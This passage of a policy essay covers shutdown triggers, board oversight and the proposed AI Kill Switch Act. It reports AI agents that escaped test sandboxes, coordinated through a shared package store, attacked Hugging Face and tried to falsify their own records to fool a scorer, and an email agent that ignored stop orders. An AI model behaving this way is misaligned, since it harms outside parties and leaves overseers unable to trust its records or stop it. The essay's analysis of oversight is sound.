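If H is 50 and a needless pause in the fund's grants and investments does 1 unit of harm, pausing is justified when the probability that the fund has gone rogue exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If a needless closure does 20 units of harm, closing is justified above 20/70, or about 29%. A single alarm puts the probability at 4%, which is enough to justify a pause but well below the threshold for closure. Two independent alarms put it at 67%, which justifies closure as well.

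The main argument for a graded response is that it lets the overseer pause the fund after one alarm. The expected loss is then 1, compared with about 2.2 if she does nothing and 19 if she closes the fund. A pause also gives her time to order the second audit, which will probably show that the alarm was false. If she could only close the fund or do nothing, she would have to do nothing.

The rule compares each step with doing nothing, so passing 29% doesn't prove that closure is the best choice. If a pause would prevent all the harm while it lasted, closing the fund would add cost but no protection. But if a pause averts only 30 of the 50, because the trustees still have their contacts and can prepare a defence, closure costs an extra 19 if they are innocent and averts an extra 20 if they are guilty. Closure then beats a pause only when *p* exceeds 19/39, or about 49%. At 35%, closing the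 fund would be better than ignoring the alarms but worse than pausing it.

The result depends heavily on H, which nobody can measure. If a breach could make the fund impossible to stop later, someone might reasonably set H at 5,000, which would justify closure above 0.4%, so one alarm would be enough. But anyone who wanted to destroy a rival institution could make the same claim, since a large enough H justifies stopping almost anything. The drafter should therefore write down rough values for C and H while the fund is small and nobody is accusing it of anything.

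### Alarms that fail together

The rise from 4% to 67% depends on the two alarms being independent. If both agencies use accounts prepared by the same firm, one bookkeeping error could set off both. Suppose the second agency repeats a false alarm 50% of the time instead of 2%. It would still flag 81 of the 90 real breaches, but also 999 of the 1,998 false alarms. The chance of a real breach when both agencies raise an alarm would then be 81 in 1,080, or 7.5%. That would still justify a pause, but an overseer who believed the figure was 67% would close the fund, and in more than nine out of ten such cases there would have been no breach.

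Tests can also miss the same breaches. If two independent tests each miss 10% of breaches, only 1% will get past both. But if a single set of forged accounts can get past both tests, together they may still miss 10%, as many as one test alone.

Two alarms can be wrong at once if they rely on the same evidence, even when separate offices and staff run them. A useful second check draws on different records, uses a different method, and is overseen by people the institution cannot pay.

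### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, or "flag". OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. Some tasks turned out to be impossible because the flaw could not be used in the required way.

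In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed what the agents did next. About 1,200 agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they began looking for ways to deceive it.

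Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to evade.

The agents had been communicating in this way since May, and there had been several chances to stop them. OpenAI published a timeline in its technical report in August.

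| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave notes for one another and reach the internet | An internal team notices some of this; training and testing continue |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning OpenAI's research network | Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashes the software store, and staff find that someone has gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI takes the store offline and revokes the agents' credentials, then resumes testing on 7 July |
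| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigates, stops the tests and links its agents to the break-in on 20 July |

The break-in ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement and twenty-three days after the alert of 27 June. The decisive clue was that credentials among the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

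OpenAI's alarms worked, but the company failed to work out what they meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Pausing one test run on 27 June would have done little harm, so under the stopping rule even a small chance of serious trouble would have justified it. That was harder to see at the time, because OpenAI was launching tens of thousands of agents, and a monitor that wrongly flagged 2% of 20,000 agents would produce 400 false alarms.

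The response in early July is harder to defend on those grounds, because by then staff had found that someone had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI fixed the software flaw and restarted the tests, but the agents were still looking for ways out, and the next day they used a different flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

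In June, the run continued despite an unexplained alert. The company now plans to escalate alerts faster and to pause certain activity when staff cannot quickly establish what an alert means, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. This policy makes sense where pauses cause little disruption, but it will last only if staff can explain most false alarms quickly.

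### Why observers describe the agents differently

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees little sign of rebellion in the incident. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he said that, by most accounts, this was "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". He accepts that the breach raised real security concerns but doesn't think it justifies a government-mandated kill switch. He spoke soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, before the detailed reports in August.

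Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical review at Hugging Face, the company the agents attacked, also gave a fairly mild account. He said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). He thought it was finding out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, meaning it conflicted with the company's intentions. It attributes this to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. It also stresses that its commercial products have protections that the tests lacked. When it reran the evaluation with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. That is useful evidence about the product, although OpenAI designed the measurement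 after the event and stands to benefit from a favourable result.

Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the agents' reasoning. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks, and they researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained a falsified step, usually a small trial that was easy to spot. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, because their main target was the scorer. But human investigators rely on the same records, so a method developed to fool the scorer could also fool them.

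Cotra goes further than the joint report. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her as writing that this incident, compared with those of six months earlier, felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is one investigator's personal judgement, not a finding of the inquiry.

These accounts conflict less than they seem, because they answer different questions. Thierer is right that the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them. But a system can exceed its mandate while pursuing an assigned goal, as a salesman does when he bribes a customer to make a sale. Nobody at OpenAI had authorised an attack on another company, so the agents had gone rogue even if they had no malicious intent.

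The agents' reasons still matter for predicting what they would do next, but the evidence about those reasons is weaker. There were too many records for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They saw no specific case of it lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk says the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. This illustrates the problem of dependent alarms, since a model reviewing similar models may share their mistakes.

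OpenAI also set the terms of the inquiry, which covered about a week of activity, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review future investigations, with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data. They could then test whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions, which records of a single incident cannot show.

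A trigger for a pause can avoid most of this argument if it is based on conduct instead of motive. For AI agents, the listed conduct could include communicating through an unapproved channel, using credentials that nobody issued to them, and trying in any way to alter their own records. OpenAI had evidence of unapproved communication in May, long before anyone could have said what the agents were trying to achieve.

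## Boards with the power to reform or halt

A trigger has no effect unless someone is required to act on it. In an institution, that duty usually falls to a board. A board can serve as the halting authority only if its members have information, votes and an income that the institution cannot take away. There are several ways to provide each, all with drawbacks.

### Who appoints and pays the members

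The pandemic fund's trustees could appoint the board that oversees them, but they would be tempted to pick people who would never stop the fund. A company's investors watch its board more closely because their own money is at stake. A halt usually costs them money, though, so the people they appoint will hesitate to order one.

Board members can instead choose their own successors. This protects them from trustees and investors, but nobody can easily remove them if they become lazy or reckless. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) call such people "agents without principals" because they answer only to themselves.

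An outside appointer, such as a court, is harder for the institution to influence but may know little about its work. One compromise for the fund is a five-member board to which a court appoints two members, the public audit office two and a scientific academy one, so that no single appointer controls a majority. If members serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, anyone trying to take over the board needs three years to replace a majority. Removing a bad majority would take just as long, so the court should also be able to dismiss a member for proven misconduct.

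If the board depends on the fund for its annual budget, the trustees can cut its staff when it asks awkward questions. The founders could avoid this by putting several decades of running costs into a separate account when the fund begins. Board members also shouldn't profit from the growth of the institution they oversee. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI owns 26% of the company, and its directors decide which causes receive the nonprofit's money. Fried and Reiter expect this to make the directors a little less willing to sacrifice profit.

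### What members may see without asking

OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward, according to Fried and Reiter. Boards often see only what managers choose to show them, and when a board requests a particular document, managers learn what it suspects.

Standing access avoids both problems. The fund's banks could send statements directly to the board, and its auditors could report every alarm to the board and the trustees at the same time. An AI company could give its board the same security alerts that its engineers receive. The board would also need its own investigators to interpret the alerts, since OpenAI's alarms before the Hugging Face break-in were of little use while nobody understood them.

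The main argument against standing access is that more people can then leak secrets. For example, a fund for fighting pandemics may hold research on dangerous viruses. Its charter could limit access to such files to one or two board members with security clearance, as long as the trustees don't choose those members.

### How many votes each step should need

Suppose each of the five members has a 60% chance of voting to act when the fund has broken its limit, because some will hesitate or misread the evidence, and a 10% chance when it has not. If they decide independently, the board's chance of acting in each case depends heavily on how many votes are required.

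| Votes needed, out of five | Chance of acting on a real breach | Chance of acting against an innocent fund |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 41% |
| Two | 91% | 8% |
| Three | 68% | 0.9% |
| Four | 34% | 0.05% |

A needless inspection does little harm, so a single vote could start one. Two votes could impose a pause of, say, ninety days. Three could order a reform, such as replacing a trustee or selling a company, and four could close the fund. A four-vote rule would miss two-thirds of real breaches in a single ballot. That is tolerable only if the pause continues while members gather evidence and vote again.

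Real members discuss the case and hear the same briefings, so their votes will not be independent. If the chair always persuaded everyone to vote the same way, the board would act on 60% of real breaches and against 10% of innocent funds, whatever the threshold. Members could reduce this effect by writing down their votes before the discussion.

Employees could have votes too. They often see misconduct first, and a stop is hard to carry out without their help. But they may lose their jobs because of a stop, and many employees of AI companies own shares. A sensible compromise is to let a small fraction of the staff start an inspection by secret vote, without giving staff the power to block a pause.

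Another option is a safety committee with a veto. Its members are responsible only for safety, and they don't have to persuade a majority of directors who also worry about revenue. But a veto lets them stop a product without letting them reform the company that built it, and managers may argue that a decision has nothing to do with safety. OpenAI now has such a committee. The company's earlier board had much broader powers but lost control of the company within five days of using them.

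### How OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and gave way

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its business into a company that could take investors' money, and the nonprofit's board kept full control. The board's task was to make sure artificial general intelligence was safe and benefited all of humanity. OpenAI advised investors in writing to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because the mission came before profit.

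By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley.

At noon on Friday 17 November, the directors, without Brockman, told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the company, had learned of the dismissal only minutes before the announcement.

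Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and stood by Altman's dismissal. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new research team.

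On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman. On Wednesday the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, every remaining director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

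The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court reversed its decision. But OpenAI was worth little without its staff, who had somewhere else to go. Many also had money at stake. Steve Newman writes in Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* that senior employees were about to receive multimillion-dollar payouts from a share sale that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that the sale would have collapsed without Altman.

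One of Newman's readers disagreed with this explanation, and thought many people had supported the board at first because they assumed Altman had done something bad, then turned against it when no such reason appeared. The directors' real reasons are still disputed. Fried and Reiter think safety concerns played at least some part. Newman quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who interviewed both sides and concluded that the directors simply felt unable to govern Altman.

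Both explanations of the defeat are plausible, and they call for different preparations. If the board lost because of money, it needed an advance agreement with Microsoft or some other way to stop the staff from moving there together. If it lost because of the lack of reasons, it needed evidence ready to publish the same day, or at least to show to someone the staff trusted.

A less drastic option would have helped in either case. Newman says that three directors had wanted to act for some time, reportedly got a fourth vote when a decision by Altman upset Sutskever, and then hurried because Sutskever might change his mind. If two directors had been able to pause new releases for ninety days, they could have gathered evidence first instead of starting with the most drastic step.

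### What OpenAI's overseers can halt now

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, which is a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation must balance investors' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company. On safety and security, however, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not investors' returns.

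The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair must be a Foundation director who doesn't sit on the company's board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose approval OpenAI needed, set these conditions, which Fried and Reiter quote. If the committee neglects its task, the attorneys general can in principle intervene, though Fried and Reiter doubt that they would have the will or the means to do so effectively.

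These powers are more useful for stopping a dangerous AI model than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because they apply to the model itself and allow milder steps. But the published wording refers to halting a *release*, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. The committee also oversees development and can demand other measures at that stage. It is less clear whether the committee could order an internal test to stop, because OpenAI has not published the full list of the committee's powers.

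The committee's independence is also limited. All but one of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board, so most of the people who would decide whether to order a halt also run the business that would lose money from it. The staff could still threaten to leave if the committee ordered one.

### Anthropic's trust and the power to override it

Anthropic, another public benefit corporation, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with up to five trustees. They serve one-year terms, choose their own successors after consulting the company, and have no financial stake in it. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as an independent body meant to help the company achieve its public benefit mission. The trust acts by electing and removing company directors. It cannot halt a model, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive either.

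When Fried and Reiter examined this structure in spring 2026, the trust chose four of the seven directors. That majority was 57% of the board, but some decisions could require 61%. For those decisions, the trust's directors would have needed the support of a fifth director or a particular one chosen by investors.

A large enough majority of shareholders could also override the trust by changing its terms without the trustees' consent, and so presumably remove the trustees and the directors they had chosen. Anthropic did not disclose how large the majority had to be. The trust's legal advisers call this a failsafe and say that the required majority grows over time, because commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch", although it would remove the overseers without shutting down the AI.

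Anthropic revised its voting structure as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust elects a majority of the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the founders hold this power through a single special share, and that each founder who stays has one vote on how to use it.

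The trust can probably reach a board majority only with a director whom the founders have accepted. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors alone, and the other shareholders, including the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and the founders will probably control the committee.

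Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would protect Anthropic from impatient outside investors, but the trust could do little to restrain the founders if they themselves went too far. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

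| | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic after its October 2026 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseers | The Foundation's existing directors | The existing trustees, after consulting the company |
| Their control of the company's board | They appoint every director | They elect three of seven directors and nominate a fourth |
| What they can halt directly | Releases of models, through the safety committee | Nothing; they depend on the directors they elect |
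| Who can intervene against them | The two attorneys general, in principle | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |

### The Ben & Jerry's risk

Critics of boards like these usually worry that members will give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that board members may also do too much, hurting investors and setting back their own cause. They call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream maker.

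When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the board, which wanted sales in Israel to end, announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream there. Unilever then faced boycotts and lawsuits, and several US states sold its securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

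Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board nearly destroyed the investors' stake, Altman stayed, and researchers with a reputation for caution, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter expect companies that set up such boards in future to copy Anthropic and let investors remove them. They think investors would seldom use this power when humanity was really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism, so it would mostly deter the boards' unreasonable decisions.

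This argument rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with such boards, and the one at Ben & Jerry's worked tolerably for twenty years. Sutskever and Murati might have left OpenAI anyway. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Fried and Reiter also say they don't know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good or bad for society. For a shutdown procedure, that question matters more than whether the arrangement is good for investors.

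Their confidence in investors is also hard to justify when breaches are rare. In the earlier example, pausing the pandemic fund after a single alarm was justified even though 96% of such alarms were false. A board that followed this rule correctly would nearly always seem to have paused for nothing. Investors who judged the board by results would conclude that it was unreasonable and remove it, perhaps just before a real breach.

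A charter can let others remove a board without letting them cancel its decisions. For example, a vote to dismiss the fund's board could take effect after six months and leave any current pause in force until new members had reviewed it. The delay would give a sound board time to make its case while limiting how long a reckless one could do damage.

Later events at Ben & Jerry's also show why an institution should not be able to rewrite the rules on who may oversee it. Its new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified the chair and two other independent directors. When it also told directors to sign its code of conduct, the remaining independent members resigned instead. Former directors are challenging the changes in court.

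### Why people hesitate to stop something

Even a well-designed board may not act in time. Newman points out that a shutdown harms particular people, such as shareholders, staff and customers, who will complain loudly, while its benefit, a somewhat smaller chance of disaster, is spread over everyone. People in charge are also used to the ordinary reasons to keep going, whereas a reason to stop is usually new, confusing and easy to dismiss.

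A successful stop also prevents the harm that would have shown it was necessary. If NASA had delayed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* because of the cold, there would have been no explosion to show that the engineers were right to worry.

The stopping rule from the last section, which counts the harm to everybody, justifies a pause when the probability of disaster, *p*, is above about 2%. Suppose one board member expects any pause to harm her by 2 units through lost friends and bad press, even if she is right, because nobody will see the disaster she prevented. If a disaster would harm her by 5 units, since many others would share the blame, she is better off pausing only when 5*p* > 2, or when *p* is above 40%. When *p* is between 2% and 40%, she is better off not pausing, even though a pause would benefit the public.

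Delay makes the problem worse because each postponement can look reasonable. Newman recounts that in 2022, NASA managers left the *Artemis I* rocket on its launch pad as a storm approached because moving it indoors would have disrupted the schedule. They kept persuading themselves that the winds would be manageable. By the time a hurricane was clearly forming, it was too late to move the rocket.

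People can hesitate even when they have nothing to lose. Perez reports that two of the riders who did not press the stop button at Davis station pulled briefly at the trapped man before moving on, and that the first call for help came only after about twenty minutes. He also cites research that found at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. That makes the Davis case unusual and suggests that some riders wanted to help but did not think of the button. Board members who have never practised a shutdown might make the same mistake.

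Newman would give the shutdown decision to an independent body, probably part of government, modeled on the range safety officer who decides when to destroy a rocket that has gone off course. He would also set clear criteria, rehearse the procedure, and warn customers not to rely on an advanced AI system for critical services. Even then, he considers "we can always shut it down" a very doubtful safety plan, because a rogue system might act too quickly or hide its actions.

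A charter can also make a pause the default. An alarm from the fund's auditor could start a pause automatically, and the board could need four of its five votes to lift it. If everyone votes, this has the same effect as letting any two members impose a pause. The two rules differ when members are away, abstain or ask for another week of data, because delay then keeps the fund paused. If the audit wrongly flags 2% of the years in which the fund did nothing wrong, it will cause about one needless pause every fifty years.

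### Promises to halt oneself

A company can promise to stop its own work without an outside board. Anthropic used to pause development of a model that could be classed as dangerous, but in February 2026 it said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition.

The exception is reasonable because a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival that builds the same model anyway. But when several companies make the same exception, their promises can all lapse at once. Suppose two companies each promise to pause unless the other has a comparable model. Once both have released one, neither has to stop, however dangerous the models are.

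OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in August and September 2026. These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes accept a setback for safety when no binding promise requires it. They are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for as long as necessary while its rivals continued, because in a voluntary pause the company decides what to stop and when the danger has passed, and it can choose a pause short enough to tolerate.

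Some people in the industry want a joint arrangement instead. Perez recounts that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside the companies and coordinating checkpoints as capabilities grow. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay the same day.

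Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as committing the company to accept the evaluators but not to slow down alone. Evaluators could give an overseer the ongoing access that OpenAI's old board lacked, but they could not stop anything themselves. Perez notes that the proposals concern the pace of development and leave open who may halt a system already in operation.

*Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’* (Hinks, 2023) reports a Harvard specialist's view that corporate governance cannot handle potentially catastrophic risks from AI and that public governance is inevitable.

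### Overseeing a system more capable than the board

Board members seldom know as much as the people they oversee. Most legislators understand monetary policy less well than a central bank's economists, yet they can still hold the bank to account. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that this works because legislators have several separate checks. They can see whether inflation has met its target, question officials with help from their own economists, and replace the bank's leaders. If the bank's reasoning is hard to follow, the other checks still work.

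Rost then imagines an AI system that has authority over one area of government and abilities far beyond those of any person or institution. Its overseers could not evaluate its explanations. They might see good results but could not tell whether the system had caused them, and they could not rule out that it had found a way around a sanction. These checks would all fail together because they all depend on people being able to judge the system's performance for themselves, as in the earlier example of two audits that rely on the same forged accounts.

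Rost separates reasoning that people cannot yet inspect from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. Better tools for looking inside AI models may help with the first kind, but they would not enable a board to understand the second.

The paper is about an AI system that governs people. A company's directors are in a better position because the model they oversee has no legal authority over them. Rost still expects the same joint failure wherever AI systems outgrow their overseers faster than the tools for understanding those systems improve. Rost accepts that a board can judge a moderately more capable system by its track record, as patients judge a surgeon. But a far more capable system could anticipate and influence the measures used to judge it.

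The paper's most useful idea for a board is that using an override should never require more ability than the overseers have. Triggers based on conduct meet this condition, because a director doesn't have to understand an agent's plan to see that it used a password nobody gave it. The condition is much harder to meet for a system that causes harm only through advice that looks excellent.

Rost's imagined arrangement also requires people to renew the system's authority at regular intervals. Rome set a similar limit on its dictators, whom it appointed in emergencies for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. Rost cautions that the limit worked because a dictator still lived among people who could make him suffer for staying on.

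An expiry date helps a board that cannot judge a system well, because those who want to keep it running have to make their case again. But the board may come to depend on the system and renew it every time, or widen the system's mandate because it has performed well. Switching the system off for a few days before each renewal vote would let members find out whether they could still manage without it.

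## Laws that let governments order an AI system stopped

A company's board can order an AI system stopped only while staff and owners respect its authority, and OpenAI's directors lost that authority within five days. Government powers such as fines and court orders don't depend on the company, but officials need a law that lets them use those powers to stop an AI system. In June 2026 the United States had no law written for this purpose, so officials used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and the company complied under protest, although Perez finds that the request rested only on voluntary agreements. A week before the action against Anthropic, the White House had recognised the risks of frontier models and AI agents in an executive order, but the order did not specify who could halt them.

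Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the government order a shutdown. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office complains that officials had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June.

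### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Lieu published a draft of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) dated 13 July. It would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover a company that runs such a system, or a product that incorporates it, and offers it to others as a service, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a tracker's summary of the introduced bill, gives the same thresholds.

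In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava reads the act as covering frontier developers and the firms that build the first layer of products on their models. That is slightly broader than state AI safety laws, which mostly cover the developers. She does not think the act would apply to an ordinary business that gives its staff ChatGPT.

Because the revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, it could miss a fast-growing newcomer. If a new company released its first model in March 2027 and earned $3 billion from it by December, the duties would not apply until January 2028, because the company earned nothing in 2026. An established company would probably stay covered because of revenue from its older models. A developer that kept a powerful first model for its own research would not be covered at all, since it would have no customers for the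 model.

The Department of Homeland Security could close some of these gaps by updating the definitions. The Secretary, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, would have to update both within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. The Secretary would have to consider factors that include the burden on small businesses, a model's abilities in areas such as cyberattack and weapons, and how its developer makes the weights available. The dollar thresholds could therefore change, and the department would decide much of what the law eventually covers.

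### What companies would have to build

A covered company would need the technical means to stop inference (running a model to produce answers), cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The sponsors say the bill would establish a graded response, but the draft only obliges the department to consider requiring one. The possible steps include slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling a single capability, and suspending the model. A company might also move whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version, which could keep a disruption at a hospital from becoming an emergency.

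The draft sets no maximum time for a shutdown and does not require companies to rehearse one. The department could add both requirements by rule, but it would have only 90 days after enactment to issue binding rules, compared with 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. If a company corrected a minor violation or technical defect within 30 days of discovering it, the law would not treat it as a violation, so a shutdown switch might stay broken for a month without penalty.

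### Which incidents would allow a shutdown order

The government could order a stop only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft defines four kinds.

| Incident | Must it have caused harm? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | Yes: at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
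| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario | No |

Three of the four require no harm, so officials could sometimes act before a disaster. Most of the examples of lost control describe conduct that investigators can check from records, such as a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Concealing an "intention" is harder to establish, as the Hugging Face investigators found.

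The definition of loss of control also sets no minimum severity. Summer Yue's email agent kept deleting messages after she told it to stop, and on a literal reading that incident might qualify if the agent ran on a covered model. An order would have to be proportionate, so the government probably wouldn't shut down a model over a few hundred emails. But companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. If a company's agents handled 100 million tasks a day and pursued an unintended goal in one task per million, the company would have to send the department 100 reports a day, and the serious ones would be easy to miss.

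Another gap in the draft bill is that officials could not issue an order under this power until a covered incident had occurred, even if they had good reason to expect a catastrophe. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but in the draft, evidence of a credible risk is relevant only to the graded response that companies might have to build.

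### Whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face attack

None of the four incidents counts if it happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing". This exception is useful because safety researchers deliberately tempt models to hide things or resist shutdown, and every such result could otherwise count as an incident.

Rep. Ted Lieu's office says his bill addresses the problems caused when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) treats the bill's coverage of that attack as an open question, because the breach began during a test of the agents and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents attacked another company's computers, since they were no longer in a controlled environment. OpenAI could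 answer that the draft bill requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming and never defines structured testing.

A court might eventually settle this, but not quickly enough for an emergency. Congress could instead state that the exception ends as soon as a system acts outside its test environment. The sponsors' other example, the June action against Anthropic's models, fits the definitions no better, because officials cited a way around the safeguards, not anything the models had done on their own.

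### How an order and an appeal would work

The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance through audits, inspections or technical records, which is a clear improvement on the sworn statement in the Everalbum case.

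A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the order arrived on Monday morning and the company petitioned on Wednesday morning, the Secretary would have until the following Monday to decide. Silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no deadline for the court to rule.

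The Secretary would have to report the order and the reasons for it to Congress, again with no deadline. The public might learn much less, because under the bill, freedom-of-information laws would not apply to non-public information that companies submit. The exemption would protect trade secrets and details that attackers could use, but it would also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the department had overreacted or ignored a warning.

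After notice and a hearing, the department could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earned $500 million a year from its models would take in about $1.4 million a day, less than the smaller fine, so it could not afford to defy an order for long. For a company that earned $50 billion, the larger fine would be about 15% of a day's revenue. The department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could go to court. For the richest companies, a court order that could be enforced through contempt would probably matter more than the fines.

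### Where the bill stands and how its rivals differ

PRIA had twelve cosponsors by October, ten Democrats and two Republicans, and no recorded votes. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will be in a stronger position because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-ranking post and will control the House from January.

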